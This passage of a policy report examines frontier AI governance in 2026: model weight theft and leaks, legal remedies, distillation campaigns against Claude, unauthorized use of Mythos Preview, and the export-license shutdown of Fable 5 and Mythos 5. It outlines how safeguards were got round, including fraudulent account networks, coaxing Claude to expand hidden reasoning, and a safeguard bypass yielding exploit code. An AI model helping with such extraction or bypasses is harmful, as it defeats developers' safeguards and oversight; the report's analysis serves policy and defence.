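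Developers also cannot monitor how people use leaked or stolen copies of their models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how Anthropic found in 2026 that some customers had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It could do this only because the requests passed through its own servers. If someone had run a stolen copy of the same model, Anthropic would not have seen the requests, and the copy would not have received the improved safeguards.

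A leak undermines a deployment license most when an agency wants to withdraw it. Withdrawal shuts down the only version with filters, monitoring and a responsible owner, while people with unprotected copies can keep using the model. The agency may still be right to withdraw the license, since most customers will not look for a leaked copy. But it can no longer end all use of the model, and in some cases it might do better to keep the licensed service open for people who need to defend themselves.

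### What the law can still reach

Law is more useful against people who distribute or sell a leaked model than against those who run one privately. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets an owner send a takedown notice to a website hosting the file. A site that removes the file promptly is protected from liability for what its user posted. If the user objects, the site generally restores the file after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court.

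A takedown notice must allege copyright infringement, and it is uncertain whether copyright covers model weights. American law requires a human author, and a computer calculates weights automatically. An owner can point to the human choices that went into the data and training, but an opponent can reply that nobody chose the numbers themselves. Websites have usually complied with notices even though this question is unsettled, as GitHub did with LLaMA, because removing a file takes almost no effort.

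Torrents are much harder to stop, because the owner would have to pursue every person who shares the file. Pirate Face, a website that publishes torrent links to open models, advertises that nobody can take them down. Sharing most of those models is lawful, but a stolen model can be shared the same way. Courts can order search engines or internet providers to block particular pages, which keeps casual users away but does little to stop determined ones.

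Cloud companies are a better target for enforcement, because most people have to rent the computers that a large model needs. A provider can close the account of a customer who runs a stolen model, if it finds out. It could look for the file's hash, a short number computed from the contents that identifies the file. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so a thief who retrains or compresses the model escapes this check. Checking how the model behaves would work better, but the provider would have to inspect its customers' private work, which few would accept. A deployment license could help, because a cloud company in the country that requires one could lawfully refuse to serve any unlicensed frontier model to the public, whoever owned the copyright.

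Trade-secret law fits weights better than copyright does. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner can sue a thief and anyone who acquired the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it was stolen. In extraordinary cases, a judge can order the seizure of property without warning the other side, to prevent a secret from spreading. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect the secret, which gives developers a reason to invest in security. The information must also still be secret. Once many people have downloaded the weights, a court might find that nothing remains to protect, although the original thief would still owe damages.

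Criminal law also treats intruders differently from insiders. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who enter a computer without authorization or reach parts of it that are closed to them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the statute does not cover someone who misuses information they were entitled to see. The NovelAI intruder would plainly be guilty under the statute, but a researcher who had permission to download LLaMA and then posted it probably would not. Prosecutors can still use trade-secret law against insiders, as they did against Ding. Criminal law does little to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never travels to the United States.

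The last possible defendant is the developer. A person injured by someone using a stolen model could sue the developer for negligence, and would have to show that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the injury. Carelessness is becoming easier to show. A court could measure a company's security against RAND's levels, and after the reports of December 2026 no leading developer could call an attack by a state unforeseeable.

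A victim would find it difficult to prove that the developer caused the harm. American courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's deliberate crime, and here there would be at least two criminals, the thief and the person who used the model. The victim would also have to show which model the criminal used, which is hard if someone has altered it, and that a free model would not have worked as well. Liability might even discourage developers from reporting thefts. A duty to protect weights and report their loss, with penalties that apply whether or not anyone is harmed, avoids these problems.

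### What a thief still needs

Taking the file does not give a thief everything that the developer has. The most important thing missing is computers. Kimi K3's weights fill 1.56 terabytes, and an AI chip of the kind that was standard in 2023 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so merely holding the model takes

1,560 ÷ 80 = 19.5,

or 20 chips, before leaving any room for the work itself. With newer chips of 288 gigabytes, six would do. That is too much for a hobbyist at home and well within the means of a criminal group, which could rent such machines for tens of thousands of dollars a month. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies as agents, takes a data center.

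Compression lets people run leaked or stolen models on less powerful hardware. A 70-billion-parameter model like Miqu takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits, which a powerful workstation can handle. Within weeks of the LLaMA leak, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops. Compressed models are usually somewhat less accurate, but Miqu was a compressed copy and still impressed the people who tried it.

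A thief also lacks the software that turns a model into a capable agent, although anyone can write a version of that software, and the Claude Code leak showed how Anthropic does it. The thief doesn't get the next model either. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the best closed models but beats some of them in certain tests. If open models stay that close, a closed model may be worth stealing for only months, though that is long enough for a spy or an extortionist to benefit.

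The need for computers therefore offers the least protection against the thieves whom developers are least able to stop. It holds back amateurs and small gangs, but security at level 3 should stop them anyway. A state that could defeat that security probably has its own data centers, so no cloud company could close its account and no American court could order a search.

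## Copying a model's abilities through access to it

A developer can keep a model's weights secure and still lose control over who can use the model's abilities. People may use a restricted model without permission, or a rival may collect a model's answers and train another model on them. Both happened to Anthropic in 2026.

### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a few people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed source and documents, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

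Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, explains that the group guessed where the model was located, using details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training company. The group also used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that did evaluation work for Anthropic.

The group obtained only the use of the model, although the headline calls this a leak. Nobody has reported that the group took the weights, and Anthropic saw no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems. The claim that the group didn't use the model for hacking rests on the word of Bloomberg's source.

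Anthropic could stop such use by closing the account, whereas no developer can cut off access to leaked weights. But it has to find the account first, and the group reportedly still had access when the story broke. People would also keep the answers they had already received. Someone who had used Mythos Preview to find an unknown flaw in a web browser, for example, would still know about the flaw.

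A deployment license might not have covered the contractor whose credentials the group used. The state laws don't count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment, so a license that used their definition would apply to the selected companies but not necessarily to the contractor. A license could instead set security conditions for everyone with access, including testers.

### How distillation works

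In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distilling a competitor's model takes four steps.

1. The developer gets access to the teacher. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so companies there have used resellers that run thousands of fake accounts.
2. It sends the teacher a large number of tasks that exercise the abilities it wants, such as fixing software. It can write these tasks itself or reuse its own customers' conversations.
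3. It saves the answers, with as much of the teacher's reasoning as it can get, and discards the bad ones.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers, one token at a time.

The last step uses the same arithmetic as ordinary training. For each token the teacher wrote, the computer calculates a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave that token. A probability of 20 percent gives a penalty of −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and a probability of 60 percent gives about 0.51. The computer adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total penalty over all the saved answers, and the student gradually comes to answer as the teacher would. This process doesn't copy the teacher's weights, and the student may have far fewer weights than the teacher.

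The teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the student learns from the scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude this way.

The teacher's reasoning is especially valuable because it shows the student how to reach an answer, so developers try to hide it. Claude returns a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can use to look up its full reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions, and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a related flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning between the company's models.

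Distillation can transfer abilities beyond those it targets. Anthropic found in its own experiments that a distilled model could help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the answers used to train it contained little about either subject. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible because general reasoning is useful for almost any task.

The student's developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it, because the student does not receive the teacher's weights. The student also may not match the teacher's abilities. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the copies in an April memo as similar models that sell for less but lack the originals' full abilities.

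The teacher's safeguards don't reliably transfer either. Filters on the teacher's servers have no effect on the student. A student might learn to refuse some requests if its training data included refusals, but a developer collecting useful answers has little reason to keep the refusals.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it published larger figures and accused more companies. The table gives Anthropic's minimum counts.

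| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, over 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | Not accused | 151 million, from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | 3.4 million, over 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | 400,000, over 20 days in March and April |

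The totals are hard to compare because they cover different periods. Moonshot's total is larger than DeepSeek's September figure, but it works out at about 250,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 860,000 for DeepSeek. Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected.

Moonshot's customers unknowingly supplied some of its training material. Anthropic found that in one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers as if they came from its own model, Kimi. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

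In February, OpenAI made its own accusation in a memo to the House committee on China. It wrote that it had seen evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies (Defense One, 2026). According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically and used intermediaries to get around OpenAI's access restrictions.

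The US government supported the companies in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. CyberScoop reports that the agencies named Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and wrote that distillation was the core of those companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

On July 22, about a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. Hamit (2026) reports in *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Kratsios described an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection. But Chow (2026) notes in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone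 into K3.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable went public on July 1 and K3 launched on July 15. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that copyright does not cover a model's outputs.

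Xian's argument has two weaknesses. Customers could use Fable before July 1, which was the day it came back after a government order took it offline in June. A developer can also add distilled answers late in a model's training. Even so, Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim about Fable. The requests that Moonshot forwarded went overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and the only attempt to copy Fable that the report describes was Zhipu's.

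None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published its account. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer a request sent outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry said accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis".

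### How much of the ability is copied

Moonshot probably trained on Claude's answers. Besides Anthropic's account records, K3's own answers provide some evidence. The Insider's report on Moonshot AI describes a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a notable share of its answers. A model could learn to do this from Claude conversations posted online, so the analysis doesn't prove that Moonshot collected the text covertly. It also doesn't show how much K3 improved from training on Claude's answers.

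Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much distillation improved Kimi. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* makes this point, and Just Security, which favors sanctions, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is difficult to measure from outside. Moonshot could measure it by training two copies of the same model, one with the distilled answers and one without, and comparing them. Outsiders can test the finished Kimi K3, but they have no version trained without the distilled answers to compare it with.

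Remarks by Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, suggest that distillation cannot replace computing power. Liang told investors, in comments that leaked in July, that DeepSeek needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. That shortage would matter much less if copying answers were enough. Anthropic likewise says that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The agencies call distillation the "core" of Chinese strategy. That may be right about how much effort the companies put into it, but it does not show how much of their models' ability comes from it.

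### What a deployment license would miss

Even partial copying makes a deployment license less effective. Suppose an American agency licenses a model for sale through an API, on condition that its developer filters requests about weapons. A foreign company then distills the model and publishes the weights of its copy, which lacks the filters. The licensed developer has followed every rule, but the license doesn't cover a copy made abroad, so the public can now download some of the ability that the agency wanted to restrict.

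The license would still have some value because the copy comes later and is probably weaker, which gives people time to prepare. The agency could also require the developer to verify customers' identities, hide the model's reasoning and look for suspicious patterns in requests. Such measures can work. Anthropic found that Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking ability because the safeguards spoiled the results, but that Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, where they judged the safeguards to be weaker. Strict conditions on one model may therefore achieve little if a similar model has looser ones.

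Banning accounts is also less effective against distillation than against a few forum users. A banned company keeps the answers it has already saved. Resellers replace banned accounts, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need an account to collect them.

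Governments can act against the copier instead. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in Congress that would create a public list of those responsible for extracting models' abilities and authorize sanctions against them. Lawsuits and prosecutions are less promising. The law is unsettled on whether a model's outputs can be trade secrets. Using fake accounts may break hacking laws, but American prosecutors would struggle to reach defendants in China.

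If the copier is in the same country, it might need a license for its own model. That depends on how the law identifies frontier models, and a compute threshold is poorly suited to finding copies. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Suppose a student with one trillion parameters learns from 23 million exchanges, the number that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, and each contains 2,000 tokens. The student then trains on 46 billion tokens, which takes

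6 × 10¹² × 4.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ operations.

That is about 0.3 percent of the 10²⁶-operation threshold in the American state laws. The length of the exchanges is a guess, but even if they were ten times as long, the total would be below 3 percent.

The state laws also count the student's earlier training, so they would cover a copy built on a model already near the threshold, but not one built on a smaller model. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below even the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, and distillation would add very little to that.

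A legislature could count the computing used to train the teacher model as well, but the rule would then cover a homework project trained on a few hundred of Claude's answers. New York's original law avoided that with its $5 million minimum for distilled models. Testing what the finished model can do would be more accurate than either approach, but someone would first have to know the model existed.

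Keeping a model internal makes distillation much harder, because outsiders cannot send it millions of requests. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it had not opened to the general public. The protection weakens if the developer trains a product on the internal model's outputs, as Anthropic may do with Model 2, because a rival can then distill the product.

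Keeping a model internal does much less to prevent theft than to prevent distillation, because the weights are still on the developer's servers. It may even make theft more attractive, since a rival that wants the model's abilities cannot buy access to it or distill it.

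## The June 2026 license requirement for two Anthropic models

No American law requires a license to release an AI model, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to require a license for access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement took effect three days after Anthropic released the models and lasted 18 days. It is the closest the United States has come to licensing the deployment of frontier models.

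### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems. Before the launch, Anthropic tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had approved the release.

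Researchers at Amazon then bypassed the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Anthropic now needed a license before giving either model to any "foreign person" in the world, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time Anthropic had to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

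After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the letter let more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5 without a license, and exempted the foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic. The letter did not mention Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list of institutions "at any time".

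A third letter lifted the requirement for both models on June 30, and the public could use Fable 5 again on July 1. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department may reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or "circumstances change". Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before.

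### The stated reason and Anthropic's objection

In his first letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not explain how they would get access or what they would do with the models. The same evening, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed minor flaws that were already known. It argued that recalling a model over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard were applied to every developer. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law to set out a fair and open process.

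Anthropic later reported that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial reason to play down the problem. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company's position in an open letter, and the government, which considers the problem more serious, has published no evidence for that view.

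The government's own testers may not have shared that view. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, denied that the order was "based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive. S&P Global (2026) reports that when asked who had assessed the risks, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but officials have not shown that this flaw was serious.

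Some people suspected a political motive because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The quick settlement makes punishment less likely to be the main reason, though it does not explain why only Anthropic received a letter. Semafor had also reported a concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Export law is better suited to that problem because it deals with who receives a technology.

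### How the export rules work

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and companies check whether they need a license to send a listed item to a particular country.

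An "is-informed" letter is quicker because the bureau privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain transactions, without first consulting the public. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, covering every country and every foreign person.

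Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, published by Mondaq (2026), finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services, but no precedent for using that concern to justify a worldwide license requirement.

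The letter also covered foreigners in the United States, through a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. For example, if a chip company in Texas shows a controlled design to an engineer from India, that counts as exporting the design to India. The rule does not apply to releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

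The department consulted fewer people than it would have for an ordinary license. Kessler told the House committee that is-informed letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress, including Jay Obernolte, the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, asked whether Lutnick had followed the 2018 act's public notice process for emerging technologies. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, which was not stated in the first letter.

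### Whether access is an export

The department's most doubtful step was to treat using a model as transferring it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes this as stretching technology transfer laws to cover "mere usage". The bureau had taken a different position on remote computing in three published opinions.

In the first, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the export rules, because the provider sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore did not have to ask about customers' nationality, which Anthropic could not check in June 2026. But the bureau warned that a provider could still need a license if it knew its service would help someone build missiles or chemical or biological weapons.

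In 2011 the bureau applied similar reasoning to staff, concluding that a cloud company did not make a deemed export when its foreign administrators monitored customers' controlled data. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the bureau generally held the user of a cloud service responsible for complying with export rules. But a provider could still make an export by sending controlled software or manuals to a foreign customer.

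The third opinion is the closest to Fable's case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) considers customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software, even if the program contained restricted encryption and the users worked for foreign governments. DeButts (2014) concluded that companies could provide such services abroad without export authorization. Fable's customers are in much the same position, because they never receive the weights.

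The opinions leave the government a possible argument, because the 2014 one says that "technology" may be exported even when software is not. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer explaining how to build a controlled hacking tool might therefore count. This theory could justify controls on some of Fable's answers, but the letter also covered harmless ones, such as a cake recipe given to a foreigner. To defend a ban that broad, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

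Distillation is another argument for requiring a license, because a foreign company with access to a model can copy some of its abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export. The essay also cites a 2016 rule under which potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The accounts that Anthropic linked to Chinese developers show that distillation is a practical concern, but they are a better reason to restrict customers who send suspiciously many requests than to require a license for every foreign user.

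In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access to controlled technology. Its passage suggests that many legislators thought the bureau lacked this power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws simply to remove doubt. The department had a good case for controlling the weights but a weak one for controlling ordinary use.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licenses for exporting the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but not for letting customers use a model through an API. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule, which it thought would stifle innovation, and stopped enforcing it. In June 2026 it imposed a stricter control on two Anthropic models than the rule would have.

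Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its legal software on Fable 5, sued the government on June 23 in a case that might have decided whether access to a model is an export. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* says the company employed developers in Canada and argued that no existing export category covered access to a model in the cloud. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) adds that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and said the order went beyond the 2018 act. Legion asked the court to cancel the order but dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No judge ruled on the argument, so the department can treat access as an export again.

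### Which uses the order covered

The order depended on nationality, so it treated some of Anthropic's own staff differently from others. The table shows who could use the models without a license under the first two letters. "American" here includes permanent residents, and "approved organizations" are those on the list of June 26. In practice, Anthropic could not offer its customers everything the letters allowed, because it could not tell which customers were American.

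| Period | Anthropic's American staff | Anthropic's foreign staff | Approved organizations | Other customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | Both models | Neither model | No list yet | American users only |
| June 26 to 30 | Both models | Mythos 5 only | Mythos 5 for all staff, Fable 5 for American staff only | American users only |

State laws do not count use by a developer's own staff as deployment. The order regulated such use, but only by foreigners. That restriction makes sense if the danger is that an employee will pass the technology to another government. It does not address the risk that a model will write flawed code for its successor or break into another company during a test, since either can happen regardless of the user's nationality.

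Rozenshtein pointed out that the order could also have kept out people Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or had studied abroad. That figure overstates how many the order affected, because it includes citizens and permanent residents. The article proposes checking individual employees according to how sensitive their work is, with the strictest checks for the few who can move weights or disable safeguards. It also reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff from frontier models, but dropped the idea from the president's June order after companies objected.

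For four days, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, although Fable was the same model with stronger safeguards. The most likely explanation is that the government's two concerns called for different remedies. The department could limit Mythos to organizations it trusted, but Fable was for the general public, so its safeguards had to be strong enough for anyone to use it.

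A deployment license that covered only the weights would treat Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one product, even though one helps with hacking much more readily than the other. If the license also covered the safeguards, it might require a new decision for changes like Anthropic's new classifier, which officials worked on closely with the company before they lifted the order.

Anthropic says it had already deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people when the letter arrived, so the shutdown disrupted customers who had done nothing wrong. In an alert on Mondaq (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies to also look for the models inside their sales software and programming tools, since a foreign employee might be using one without knowing it.

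A check before release might not have prevented this. The government had helped test Fable and, by one account, had approved it, but it learned of the bypass only after the launch. A release license therefore also needs rules for suspending it that set what evidence is enough, how long the developer has to respond and who hears an appeal. Lutnick's letters contained no such rules.

The shutdown itself worked only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

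### The executive order of June 2

Ten days before the first letter, President Trump had signed an order that relied on cooperation. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) calls it a scaled-back version of a draft he was due to sign on May 21 but rejected at the last moment, reportedly because Sacks had concerns.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

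The 30 days come before the first partners get the model, which can be well before the public does. Developers can also ask for a decision on a model they are still developing. The government might therefore see a model at a stage that the American definitions of deployment leave out. But the order does not require anyone to show the government a model, and it does not cover how a developer uses the model internally.

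The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, described the June 12 letter as the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. This is a fair criticism of the policy, but the letter is legally compatible with the order, because the disclaimer applies only to that section and another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws.

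### De facto licensing

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The center, a think tank critical of the administration, cites the letters to Anthropic and what happened to OpenAI.

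OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 widely on June 26. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence of pressure. When a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the order's process. Lutnick's wording also fits the center's argument. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes him announcing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

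The arrangement still differed from an ordinary license. No law made OpenAI wait for permission, and the center infers, without direct evidence, that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with officials. Anthropic needed a license only after it had released its models, and only for foreigners.

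These differences matter less in practice. A developer that cannot sort its customers by nationality must treat a license requirement for foreigners as if it covered everyone. It could challenge the order in court, but it would lose sales while it waited, and Legion's case shows that a dispute can end before a judge rules. Once one company has lost its best product for 18 days, its rivals will find it hard to refuse a request from the same officials.

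The center is therefore right that the government controlled when the public could use these models in June and July. It has less evidence that this amounts to a lasting system, because its sample is only two companies in one summer and the rules are secret. A better test would be whether a developer receives a letter after declining to take part and releasing a covered model anyway.

If this is licensing, it lacks most of what makes licensing fair. Developers cannot read the standard, the government has no deadline for answering, and nobody outside the government can check whether it treats rivals equally. The center warns that a president could secretly give early access to a favored company or political party. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model quickly, but wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. Several bills would write such a power into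 law.

The arrangement also gives the government the least control over the releases that are hardest to reverse. The export regulations generally exempt software that its owner has published, so they might not cover a developer that posted its weights for anyone to download, even though they would cover one that kept its weights on its own servers.

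## What a license to develop would require

Under a development license, the government would make its first decision before training rather than at release, and would make further decisions during development. No American law requires such a license, so the details have to come from proposals. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed several conditions for one. A year later, *Certified Safe* proposed a complete procedure, modeled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of airplane, to be run by a hypothetical Federal AI Administration.

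The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, has a similar structure. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need authorization from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to develop or distribute advanced models, and further approval to deploy them.

Besides creating a license, the bill would pause advanced development until the department had rules and a process for reviewing models, and it would ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would argue that the best models of 2026 already fit that description. If they do, the department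 could license only the narrow band of models advanced enough to need permission but not advanced enough to be illegal.

### The trigger

A government cannot wait to see what a model can do before deciding whether its developer needed permission to train it. *Certified Safe* therefore relies on the amount of computing that the developer plans to use, and requires approval for any run above 10²⁶ operations. Take an invented developer, Alder, which plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations spread evenly over 120 days. The run would reach the threshold after

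120 × (10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁶)) = 40 days.

If the law applied only after a training run passed the threshold, Alder could train for forty days without permission. By then it would have a usable snapshot that somebody could steal.

Lawmakers have also considered cost as a trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that set a threshold of $100 million. But a fixed sum buys more operations each year, so a cost test on its own would exempt increasingly large runs.

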